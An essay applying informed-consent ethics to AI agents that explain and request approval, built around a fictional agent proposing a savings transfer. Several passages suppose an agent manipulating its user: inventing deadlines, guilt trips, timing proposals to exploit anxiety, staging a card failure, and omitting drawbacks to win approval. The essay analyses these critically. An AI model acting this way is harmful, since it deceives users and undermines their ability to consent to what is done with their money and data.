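# AI systems that explain and persuade when a decision belongs to the user

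## What makes a decision the user's own to authorize

Some actions are permissible only if the person they affect permits them. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, and a friend may not move someone's money without asking. A person who gives such permission authorizes the action. Ethicists and lawyers call this informed consent when the person also acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and has enough information and understanding. The idea became prominent in medicine and medical research during the 20th century. It now matters for software too, because AI systems increasingly present, explain or recommend the options a person must decide on. Such a system is an AI intermediary. Some are also AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software and request permissions of their own.

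Suppose a woman lets an AI agent read her bank accounts, and it finds $10,000 in a checking account that pays no interest. The agent messages her that a savings account at another bank pays 4%, or about $400 a year, with the same deposit insurance, and that the transfer would take two days. She presses the "Approve" button below the message, and the agent moves the money. What does her approval establish?

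Suppose an AI agent proposes moving a user's money to a new account, and the transaction record shows an approval. On its own, the approval shows only that someone holding her phone pressed a button while the proposal was on the screen. She may have read every word and checked the rate. She may also have mistaken the message for a routine notice, forgotten that her rent leaves the old account the next day, or given in because the agent had already asked twice. The record would look the same in each case, so it is evidence only of compliance, meaning that a person said yes.

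The woman is fictional, but customers of just three US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America) do keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (PYMNTS, 2026). Her transfer might well fail for now, because JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said in a single week of October 2026 that outside agents cannot move customers' money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. Agents are also unlikely to empty the banks soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia (Crosman, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, 2026).

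### Permission and its parts

To authorize an act is to decide to permit something that would otherwise be impermissible. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as a limited waiver, in which a person gives up one protection for one purpose and keeps the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a certain description. If a woman agrees to let an AI agent "move $10,000 to a savings account at 4%" and it also closes her checking account, it has done something she never permitted, even if the log records her approval.

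The most influential account of what a person does in giving permission comes from the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They write that a person who authorizes an act takes responsibility for it, gives someone else the authority to carry it out, and understands that they are doing so. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorized it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often yield to doctors in much the same way.

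Software engineers use the word "authorization" in a narrower sense. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that an agent carry an access token, a digital credential that identifies both the user who delegated the task and the agent that performs it. This improves on having agents log in as the customer, because a bank can tell the two apart. But the token doesn't show whether the user understood what she was authorizing or had misread the screen.

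The literature usually divides informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. In the savings case, the agent's message is the disclosure. Comprehension is her grasp of it, and voluntariness is her freedom from control by others. Competence is the ability to perform a task, here making this particular decision. As Faden and Beauchamp point out, someone can be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not about a complicated, dangerous one, or competent this month but not next.

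In the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) prefer a list of seven elements of informed consent. It adds the recommendation of a plan, and it separates deciding in favor of the plan from authorizing it. Both changes suit AI agents, because agents constantly recommend things and a user can like a plan without meaning for the agent to carry it out.

Neither list is a definition. A physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give a well-informed consent with no disclosure at all, because her understanding is what counts. Yet most US physicians in a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite seemed to think "informed consent" meant telling the patient things. Only 26% connected the term with a patient's giving permission, and only 9% with a patient's making a choice. Developers of agents could easily come to see consent the same way, since the wording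 of the proposal is what they control most directly.

### Autonomous authorization and effective consent

Faden and Beauchamp say much of the confusion arises because "informed consent" has two quite different meanings. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Those rules may require a signature, a witness or a day's wait, and they mostly govern the conduct of the party asking.

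Autonomous authorization and legally effective consent can each occur without the other. In one example, Carol, who is nineteen, donates a kidney to her injured twin Martie after long discussions with the transplant team and with friends. She is well informed and has expected for years to face this choice. But the legal age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, and her furious parents sue the hospital for operating without authorization. Carol authorized the operation autonomously, but her consent was not legally effective. Under a North Carolina statute, consent could be effective without autonomous authorization. A signed form was valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient had not. Even if nobody had informed the patient, consent could be valid provided a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

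Both kinds of mismatch now occur with bank accounts. Some customers give their agents a username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service, as CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* in October 2026. Such a customer may know exactly what she is permitting and still not give permission that her bank recognizes. Conversely, if a system requires only that somebody press "Approve", a user who presses it without reading the request gives consent that is effective under that rule but is mere compliance.

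Agreeing to each part of a plan may also fall short of authorizing the whole. *TwiC or treat?*, an article about clinical trials that draw participants from an existing group of patients, disputes the view that people in a control group have given informed consent once they have agreed to random selection and the use of their data. It argues that they can agree to every procedure without autonomously authorizing their participation. Likewise, a user who approves an agent's eight steps one at a time, without ever considering the overall plan, may not have authorized that plan.

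Faden and Beauchamp still support using rules, and they propose comparing sets of rules much as one would compare screening tests. Other things being equal, the better set produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer that are autonomous, and accepts fewer that are not. They set no minimum score, and they allow institutions to weigh cost and efficiency as well. The proposal seems right for AI agents too, but it requires a way to tell which approvals are autonomous, and counting approvals does not provide one.

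### Ways of moving someone toward a yes

Whether a yes is voluntary depends partly on how the person arrived at it. An explanation makes something clearer, such as what the new account is or why the transfer takes two days. Rational persuasion aims to change someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject, such as the $400 a year. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. An agent that invented a deadline for the 4% rate would be manipulating the woman. *The Belmont Report*, the US health department's classic statement of research ethics, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to obtain compliance. An app that threatened to freeze the woman's account unless she agreed would be coercing her.

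A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a choice to help people choose better, such as placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Nudges are hard to classify as manipulative or not. For example, some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It is unclear whether a surgeon who chooses to present the survival rate in order to get consent is manipulating the patient.

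The surgeon has to mention one number first, so some framing is inevitable, but the entry argues that this does not excuse choosing a frame to influence the patient's decision. Passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on purpose. The same reply applies to an agent that tests whether "earn $400" or "stop losing $400" gets more approvals and then uses the more successful wording.

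The categories also overlap. *The Belmont Report* says that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. A single message may explain the transfer fairly, argue for it honestly, and include a highlighted button that also influences the user's choice.

The fact that the agent raised the subject does not count against the woman's consent. Faden and Beauchamp hold that it does not matter who makes a proposal, as long as the person authorizes it autonomously.

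### Whom the intermediary works for

An AI intermediary may explain on behalf of the requester, the party that wants the permission. A hospital's consent chatbot does this, as does a bank's assistant when it describes the bank's own product, such as the Smart Cash sweep that PYMNTS says JPMorgan is building. The requester wants a yes and influences what the intermediary says. A bank that holds a lot of money in accounts that pay no interest, for instance, may prefer that customers never think about the matter. This kind of conflict of interest is fairly visible, and research ethics has long dealt with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent gives one rationale for consent as protecting participants from investigators who are too eager to advance science and their own careers. A customer who knows that she is talking to the bank's assistant can at least allow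 for the conflict.

She has less reason to be on guard with an intermediary that advises her. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats an agent as the user's delegate and applies agency law, the law governing people who act for others. Under this rule, an agent that collected training data for its model's provider while running the user's errand would exceed its authority and wrong the user. The rule is good, but the paper's further claim that agents draw no private benefit from what they access on a user's behalf looks optimistic, because an agent's maker and the maker's business partners could benefit. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts and lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among those who can steer an agent through contracts,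 default settings or commercial incentives. In its example, an agent might prompt someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer requires the behavior, and the prompt is the same either way. In the savings case, the hidden interest might be a referral fee from the new bank. The 4% rate could be real without being the best available, and she couldn't tell that from the screen.

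Finally, the agent may itself be the requester, even with no outside money involved. It needs the user's approval to take the next step in its task. It describes its own plan and risks, and it or its developer decides which steps require asking the user. If the developer grades the agent on finished tasks, each refusal counts as a failure. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would require that a user's authorization be explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, with an extra confirmation for high-risk actions and a log that the user can inspect. Most of these requirements limit the damage that careless approval can do. Explicitness, which in the paper means that the user knows which agent may do what and for how long, bears most directly on whether the approval was careless.

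The woman's agent told her where the money should go and then asked to move it, so its advice was also an argument for granting its request. Agents with access to accounts will probably often be both adviser and requester.

### What carries over from medicine

Faden and Beauchamp would have objected to some of this vocabulary. In 1986 they considered whether people give informed consent when they withdraw money from a checking account or hire a human agent. They granted that the term could be stretched that far, but reserved it for medicine and research, where it has historically been used. AI advice resembles those settings because a party that knows more proposes something to a person who knows less, and that person makes the final decision. Medical researchers have also spent decades checking whether people understood what they had agreed to, and their studies are the best available guide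 to how often people sincerely agree to something they have misunderstood.

The comparison is weakest on time. *The Belmont Report* warns that rushing information or allowing too little time to consider it can impair a person's choice. It holds investigators responsible for making sure that participants have understood, and this responsibility grows with the risks. A patient can often think over a planned operation for days, but users spend a few seconds on an approval prompt, and saving time is a large part of why they use agents.

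The stakes are usually lower in software. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that he could always move out of a house his architect had got wrong, but could not move out of his body. Most people can move their savings back, but some things an agent does are harder to undo. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and goes on to another, though the first restaurant still has the address.

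An agent could also have to ask for consent much more often than a surgeon does, since one errand may take dozens of steps and a surgical patient signs only a few forms. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking at every step would fail as cookie banners have, by making people used to agreeing. Medical consent has never required this. Faden and Beauchamp would leave many routine, low-risk decisions to the physician, and they thought a patient could even authorize a physician to make all the decisions. A user could give an agent similarly broad authority, provided she understood how broad it was.

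Responsibility is the hardest part of informed consent to carry over from surgery to AI agents. A surgeon is an identifiable professional who can lose a license. An agent may combine a model, a memory and tools from several suppliers, and Jenkins and colleagues note that it then becomes difficult to establish who controlled a particular decision. According to PYMNTS, Bank of America was still writing liability rules with agent developers in October 2026. The user's share of responsibility is fairly clear on Faden and Beauchamp's account, since a person who authorizes an act takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, as long as the other party carries it out properly. Counting a button press as authorization therefore partly determines who bears the loss if the transfer turns out badly.

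## How much a person must understand, and which influences spoil consent

Suppose the woman with the idle $10,000 reads the agent's whole message before she presses "Approve", but mistakenly thinks the 4% rate is fixed. The new bank can in fact cut it at any time. Has she authorized the transfer? Philosophers call consent valid when it releases someone from a duty, here the duty to leave her money where it is. They disagree about how much a person can misunderstand and still give valid consent, and some think it is quite a lot.

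Faden and Beauchamp hold that autonomous authorization requires substantial, though not complete, understanding. The bioethicists Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, a 2021 article in the American Journal of Bioethics, take this to mean that she must grasp whatever facts she would consider relevant to the decision. How much her mistake matters therefore depends on her plans. A variable rate hardly matters if she means to spend the money within a month, but it matters more than anything else in the message if she is passing up a two-year deposit at a fixed 3.8%.

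Under the standard view in research ethics, people must understand whatever the researcher has a duty to tell them for their consent to be valid. Many people who join medical research don't. In a 2001 survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials, cited by Millum and Bromwich, 29% wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. The standard view would mean that most of these patients never validly consented, but hardly anyone behaves as though this were true. In 2019 Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before they give samples to a biobank. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants still missed something on the agreed list after a review and a second test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had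 missed them.

### Can people consent to what they have misunderstood?

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that consent to research can be valid even if the participant has not understood what investigators must disclose. The paper develops an argument from a 2003 article in The Lancet. In Sreenivasan's view, the standard position, which requires this understanding, mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and would shut down many otherwise ethical studies.

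Sreenivasan argues that a patient can validly consent to some clinical trials even if she misunderstands the risks. The usual reason for requiring understanding is that it lets people protect their own interests. But in the trmials Sreenivasan has in mind, an ethics committee has approved the trial, it is past the first phase of human safety testing, and its likely benefits to the patient outweigh its risks. Joining is already good for her, so she loses nothing by getting the risks wrong. Nobody thinks an ignorant refusal is invalid, and Sreenivasan sees no reason to treat ignorant consent to such a trial differently.

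Bromwich (2014) replies in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that almost no trials fit this description. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually requires extra blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and do the patient no good. Sreenivasan's main worry was the therapeutic misconception, in which patients mistake research for treatment aimed at their own good. In the few studies without extra procedures, patients who believe they are getting such treatment are right. Bromwich also explains that agreeing differs from refusing because it lets another person do what would otherwise violate the patient's rights, while a patient who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit but hasn't been touched.

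The savings transfer looks like one of Sreenivasan's favorable cases, since the deposit insurance is the same and she gains about $400 a year. But another bank gets her personal details, and she can't reach the money for two days. More importantly, no committee has checked the agent's proposal. Sreenivasan's argument relies heavily on that independent check, and a user often has only the agent's word that a proposal is good for her.

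*Taking Respect Seriously*, a reply to such critics, defends the traditional requirement and denies that ethicists have greatly exaggerated the importance of these misunderstandings. Bromwich takes a middle position. She thinks Sreenivasan's argument fails but contains a valuable idea, that the duty to inform people may have some purpose other than making sure they understand.

### Separating what one must tell from what the other must grasp

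Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat the waiver that consent involves as a transaction between speakers. The waiver can never be fully specific or explicit, and making it more specific doesn't always make it better. A forty-page account of deposit regulation would tell the woman more than the agent's message does, but she would probably take in less. The transaction requires the requester to speak truthfully, to the point, and in words she can follow.

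Dougherty's survey of the debate in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) places Manson and O'Neill among those who require patients to understand everything the requester must disclose, because a disclosure that the patient misunderstands has failed as communication. They are therefore more lenient about how much the requester says than about how much of it the patient fails to understand.

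Millum and Bromwich use a pair of cases to argue that disclosure and understanding play different roles in consent. A researcher is testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows only about A and B. She explains both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. In the second, she also knows about C but tells him exactly the same thing, and he agrees again. He understands the same facts both times, yet his consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, so a lack of understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich think his consent is invalid in the second case because the researcher controls his decision by controlling what he gets to consider.

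They conclude that a requester must disclose a fact when she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. Good intentions don't excuse her from disclosing it. For example, if a researcher leaves out a risk to spare a volunteer worry, and the volunteer would have refused had he known of it, his consent is invalid. Leaving out a fact can also mislead. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a spinal headache, so a form that lists other side effects but not this one implies that it isn't a danger.

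Millum and Bromwich ask much less of the person consenting. He must understand that somebody is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is agreeing to. He does not have to understand the risks or the purpose, just as someone can lend a car for an hour without knowing what the borrower wants it for. By this standard, the woman who mistook the rate did consent to the transfer, as long as she knew that pressing the button would send her $10,000 to another bank.

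The pair of cases also applies to AI agents. Suppose her rent leaves the old account tomorrow and will bounce if the money has gone. An agent with access to her standing orders has this information, but one with access only to her balance does not. If neither mentions the rent, she understands the same amount in both cases, but only the first agent has withheld something from her. It is less clear what counts as knowing when several companies built the system. The developer's sales team may know about a referral fee that appears nowhere in the model's input. Dougherty's definition of disclosure helps because it also covers the institution for which the person asking acts. It would be odd if a company could escape the duty to disclose by withholding information from its own agent.

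Some readers will find Millum and Bromwich's standard alarmingly low. In one case they discuss, Billy is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. The doctor explains everything clearly, but Billy stares out of the window, skims the form, asks nothing and signs. His consent may well be valid, because he knows that surgeons will open his skull. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him still seems wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty grows with the stakes. They recommend testing understanding in cases like his.

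Dougherty doubts that this extra duty is enough. He starts from the principle that a requester who fails in a duty to put someone in a good position to decide can't justify itself by pointing to consent that resulted from the failure. In one example, a surgeon doesn't mention that removing the prostate causes sterility, and operates on a man who would have refused had he known. The surgeon can't appeal to the man's consent. If the man wouldn't have cared, the surgeon was still negligent, but the consent is valid. So if the agent hid the fact that the 4% can change, its silence invalidates the woman's approval only if she approved because of that silence.

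Unlike Millum and Bromwich, Dougherty also believes that a person can understand too little to consent even when the requester has done everything it could. But he makes generous exceptions. Someone who chooses not to read a reasonable disclosure takes responsibility for not knowing what was in it. Someone who tries to follow an explanation and fails can sometimes accept the risk of going ahead, provided she knows roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

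Dougherty even questions whether people need a basic description of the act. If Taylor asks Cameron, "May I surprise you?", Cameron can apparently say yes without knowing what will happen. But if the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly object that this wasn't what anyone had in mind. Permission to surprise someone covers a vague range of acts that both people take for granted. Users who tell an agent to "do whatever's best with my savings" give it much the same permission. It plausibly covers moving the money to an insured account at another bank but not buying a speculative cryptocurrency, though no one mentioned either.

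Millum and Bromwich seem right that most minor misunderstandings leave consent intact. But the minimum understanding they require is too low to rely on alone when a mistake would do serious harm, as it would if the agent were moving the woman's retirement fund.

### Montgomery and the particular patient

The leading British judgment on what doctors must tell their patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had insulin-dependent diabetes, which often leads to large babies, and she had told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal birth. Dr McLellan did not mention the 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. They did get stuck, and the baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen. Dr McLellan told the court that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew of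 the risk, which she thought was against their interests.

British courts had officially judged such silences by what a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed. The UK Supreme Court stopped applying that test to the disclosure of risks. A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges declined to set a percentage threshold because a risk's importance also depends on its nature, what the patient hopes to gain and what else she could do.

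The part about the particular patient would be demanding for an AI agent. A bank clerk couldn't be expected to know when the woman pays her rent, but an agent that has read two years of her transactions has little excuse for not knowing. The more of a person's data an agent can see, the more it should reasonably tell them.

The judgment calls for a dialogue to help the patient understand, and it says that a doctor fails in this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. But it doesn't require doctors to test what the patient has understood. In a separate opinion, Lady Hale quoted a legal scholar who thinks the issue is whether the doctor disclosed enough to avoid being negligent, not whether the patient heard enough to consent. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, complains that US law likewise depends on what the physician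 disclosed and not on what the patient understood.

Doctors had objected that consultations are too short for such conversations. The court answered that the law should require even hurried doctors to pause and have them. Developers could make the same objection more strongly, because an approval prompt is designed to take seconds, and they would find the court's answer harder to accept.

The duty to mention alternatives has limits. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital. His cardiologist had not told him that anti-inflammatory drugs were an option, because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis that called for them. A responsible body of medical opinion supported her, and the court held that she was not negligent. The court gave the example of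 a doctor who can think of ten treatments. She may rule out six on clinical grounds without mentioning them, but she must explain the remaining four, not only her favorite. An AI agent comparing savings accounts also has to rule out some options, but it has no established profession whose opinion could show that it ruled out the right ones.

### Understanding with outside help

Few people make important decisions entirely on their own. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, point out that someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, and that nobody thinks this makes the decision less the buyer's own. They call such support "scaffolding". They argue that because people regularly depend on knowledge others hold, good scaffolding is part of what makes a decision autonomous, rather than only an aid to it. A large language model could provide it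 by answering questions at any hour and by helping a patient work out what a vague value such as "quality of life" implies for her treatment.

In one proposal, a patient first discusses her goals with her physician and then talks to a clinically validated application at home, for as long as she likes. The application writes a report of her questions and of anything she seems not to have understood, and the physician goes through those points with her before confirming consent. Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot for consent to medical procedures, is similar.

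Understanding held in this way seems to count only when it affects the person's decision. Suppose the woman asks the agent whether her rent will still clear on Friday. The agent checks and correctly tells her that it will, and she approves the transfer. A week later she couldn't explain how long payments take to clear, but she did take the rent into account, and it is hard to see what she would have gained by learning the clearing rules. Now suppose she asks nothing and approves the transfer because the agent obviously knows about banking. The agent's knowledge was available to her, but none of it affected her decision. She may still be able to authorize the transfer if she realizes that she is relying on the agent and knows roughly what she could lose, but she is then trusting the agent rather than understanding the transfer with its help.

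Allen and colleagues cite research showing that people rate their own understanding of a topic more highly when they believe that experts understand it and that they can reach those experts. Allen and colleagues consider this a sensible way to divide mental labor, but it is also a reason for caution, because an assistant could make a patient feel that she understands more even if she never asks it a useful question.

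The scaffolding may also favor some choices over others. Allen and colleagues worry that patients will defer to a computer as more objective than themselves, and that a model's questions will suggest how to weigh a longer life against a better one while the patient is still making up her mind. Commercial interests could also steer her toward lucrative procedures. They reply that doctors have biases and sponsors too, and that auditors can study how a model frames survival rates far more systematically than how a surgeon does. This reply is persuasive about the model's output, since an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times, but it is harder to find out why the model uses a certain wording.

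Comparing decisions made with and without the model wouldn't show whether it steers people, because good scaffolding should change some decisions. Allen and colleagues would therefore check whether patients' choices match the values they stated earlier, stay the same on reconsideration, and make sense in the patients' own words. They would also test what patients remember after a delay. That test fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because if understanding with help is real understanding, patients should be allowed to keep the help during the test.

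### Three accounts of manipulation

Even if a person fully understands a proposal, her consent is not valid if another party controlled her decision by illegitimate means. Coercion and lying are the clear cases. Manipulation is harder to define, and three accounts of it would set different limits on how an AI intermediary may influence a user.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions. An agent would do this if it inferred from the woman's late-night spending that she was anxious about money, and then timed its proposal for midnight. If she had known why the proposal came then, she could have waited until morning to decide.

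Some manipulation is open, which is a problem for the hidden-influence account. Suppose the agent writes, "I compared forty banks for you, and it would be a pity if all that work went to waste." This is a guilt trip, and it may work even though the user recognizes it as one. Defenders of the account can reply that something is still hidden from her, perhaps how strongly the guilt is affecting her. But people rarely know how strongly anything affects them, including sound arguments, so by that standard nearly all influence would be hidden.

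Robert Noggle, who first set out his account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), defines manipulation as trying to give someone a mental state that the manipulator considers faulty: a false belief, an inappropriate emotion, or a desire out of proportion to the person's reasons. An adviser who frightens a client about a danger the adviser sincerely believes in is therefore not manipulating, even if the danger is imaginary. The guilt trip fits the definition, because software doesn't deserve gratitude for comparing banks, and a developer who tries to make the woman feel guilty presumably knows that.

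Moti Gorin's *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation* (2014) describes a counterexample. James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him good arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself. James used only reasoning, yet he seems to have manipulated Jacques. Noggle could answer that what James did was monstrous but not manipulative. Or he could point out that James left Jacques's belief about the meaning of life unexamined because it was useful to James. The first answer is simpler, but it excludes a case that many people would readily call manipulation.

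Michael Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* that manipulators want someone to do something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person the reasons for doing it. This fits James, who used arguments only because they would work. It also fits how companies optimize software. If a developer tests hundreds of messages and keeps whichever gets the most approvals, nobody needs to intend any particular mistake. The message they keep may even be informative, but only by luck.

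However, caring about someone's reasons doesn't always make an influence innocent. An agent's developer might sincerely want customers to appreciate the value of emergency savings, and so have the agent make the woman's card fail at the supermarket. She does come to see a real reason to save, as the developer hoped, but she has surely been manipulated. Klenk could respond that she learns nothing about her actual finances from the staged failure, so a developer who cared about revealing reasons would not have used it. This reply works, but it makes "caring about reasons" mean something close to "caring about honest evidence".

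None of the accounts implies that all manipulation invalidates consent. Faden and Beauchamp require only that a person be substantially free of control by others, and Millum and Bromwich accept that a person may validly consent despite some disrespectful influence. Under Dougherty's causal test, the woman's consent is valid if she dismissed the guilt trip and approved the transfer for the $400, even though the developer treated her badly.

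### Good reasons can also intrude

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, George Tsai (2014) argues that rational persuasion, usually treated in these debates as the respectful alternative to manipulation, can also be disrespectful. People sometimes offer reasons because they don't trust someone to find or weigh them for herself. The advice conveys that distrust, and if it comes early enough, it takes away her chance to think the matter through on her own. If a woman tells her father she is unsure about her job and the next day he sends her a well-argued list of reasons to leave it, she may resent the list even if every reason is correct.

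A critic could object that she can ignore the list, and that withholding good reasons would often be worse. Tsai doesn't claim that all unrequested advice is wrong, and timing and relationship matter a great deal. Doctors have a duty to give reasons, and a patient who comes to them has asked for advice. Users ask AI systems for advice too, but an agent that monitors an account can also volunteer it, and can present a finished argument before the user has noticed there is a decision to make. The agent could meet most of Tsai's concern by waiting until she asks, or by asking what matters to her before recommending anything. Neither step does much for the validity of her consent, since someone whose adviser spoke too soon can still authorize what the adviser proposed.

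### Is the ability to persuade a threat in itself?

According to a more radical argument, an extremely persuasive adviser endangers autonomy even when it behaves perfectly. The argument draws on Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as not living under anyone's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. Suppose, similarly, that an AI system could get the woman to approve or refuse the transfer, whichever its developer preferred. If she approves after a fair explanation, she does so because the developer chose to be fair. She still depends on the developer, which can stop being fair whenever it likes, perhaps in an update she never hears about.

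The best reply is that an unused power doesn't explain her decision. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man named Black who is ready to make Jones do what Black wants, but who never has to act because Jones decides to do it for his own reasons. Frankfurt argued that Jones is fully responsible for what he does. In the same way, if the woman weighs the $400 against the inconvenience and approves, the decision comes from her own weighing, whatever the system could have done instead. Eloquent surgeons and clever friends also have persuasive powers that they mostly don't use, and we don't say that their patients and friends are unable to consent.

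Pettit's defenders can accept all of this about Jones. They are concerned with a person's standing over time, and a slave's standing is bad even on days when the master leaves him alone. Surgeons also work under licensing boards, courts and colleagues, whereas Pettit worries about power that nobody checks. The comparison with slavery is strained in other ways, because a user can usually close the app, and the argument assumes a degree of persuasive power that would need evidence. Still, the woman cannot tell from inside the conversation whether the system is holding back.

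The two sides' conclusions are compatible because they answer somewhat different questions. Frankfurt's case supports the view that her consent to this transfer is valid and that nobody has wronged her. Pettit's argument gives a reason to want outside checks on the system, such as audits or the freedom to consult a competitor, before anything goes wrong.

### The honest adviser who gives one side

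An adviser that never says anything false can still leave out important facts. For example, the agent's message could be accurate about the 4% rate, the $400, the insurance and the two days, but omit that the rate falls to 1% after six months and that her current bank would pay 3.5% if she asked.

On Millum and Bromwich's view, much depends on what the user could reasonably expect to hear. She might expect only the attractive facts from the new bank's own sales assistant. She would expect an agent that works for her to mention the drawbacks as well, so she would take its silence to mean that there are none worth mentioning. If it left out drawbacks that would have led her to decline, her consent is invalid, even if the developer merely wanted people to save more. Dr McLellan also meant well. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor need not be neutral and should explain why she prefers one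 treatment, once she has made sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each.

The accounts of manipulation agree about most versions of this agent. The omission is hidden even though every sentence is visible, and a developer who wants her to miss the drop to 1% is trying to leave her with a false picture. The accounts disagree when the developer is a sincere enthusiast who considers the later rate a trivial detail. Noggle would call such a developer mistaken rather than manipulative. Klenk would ask how the message came about, and would not accept sincerity as a defense if the developer kept the message because it won the most approvals.

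On the argument from ability, she was vulnerable even before the agent left anything out, because she depended on it to tell her what there was to know. Those who think power wrongs someone only when it is exercised will answer that a balanced agent with the same skills would not have wronged her. That seems correct, but she would find it difficult to verify that an agent is balanced, because one-sided advice made of true statements contains no false ones for her to catch. A trial with professional analysts has examined whether honest advice can settle a choice that people still believe is their own.

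She would depend less on the agent if she asked a second assistant, from another company, for the case against the transfer. The agent could also tell her that it presents only the reasons in favor. She would then no longer be reassured when it mentions no reasons against, though she would still have to find those reasons herself.

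## How understanding is measured

To find out whether the woman understood the transfer she approved, her bank could ask her how well she understood it, quiz her on the interest rate and the two-day delay, or compare the transfer with what she had said she wanted. Medical researchers have tried all three approaches, and the results often differ. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews of such measures and found no two identical definitions of the same concept. Researchers also tend to write their own questionnaires instead of reusing established ones, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

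### Tested and perceived understanding

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), one of the better instruments, scores comprehension and perceived understanding separately. Cancer researchers designed it around what US rules require investigators to tell trial participants. In Part A, patients mark each of 20 statements about the trial "disagree", "unsure" or "agree". A correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50, a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, and the score is the average. Someone who marked every statement "unsure" would get 50, so an average in the seventies is less impressive than it sounds. In Part B, patients rate their own understanding of 14 topics from 1 to 5, and researchers convert the average to a score out of 100.

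The 2001 survey of US cancer patients used the QuIC, which tested patients' understanding and asked them to rate it themselves. The average tested score was 78, and the median self-rated score was 89. The correlation between the two was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so patients' confidence was a poor predictor of what they knew. Ninety percent were satisfied with the consent process, although most did not know that their treatment was unproven.

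Average self-ratings can match average test scores even when individuals misjudge their own understanding. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) had 275 Romanian adults read an online scenario about a minor diagnostic procedure. On average, participants scored 6.8 out of 8 on the test and rated their understanding at 4.2 out of 5. But the correlation between the two was 0.35, so self-ratings accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in test scores. A developer who relied on asking "Do you understand?" would often be reassured by users who understood less than they thought.

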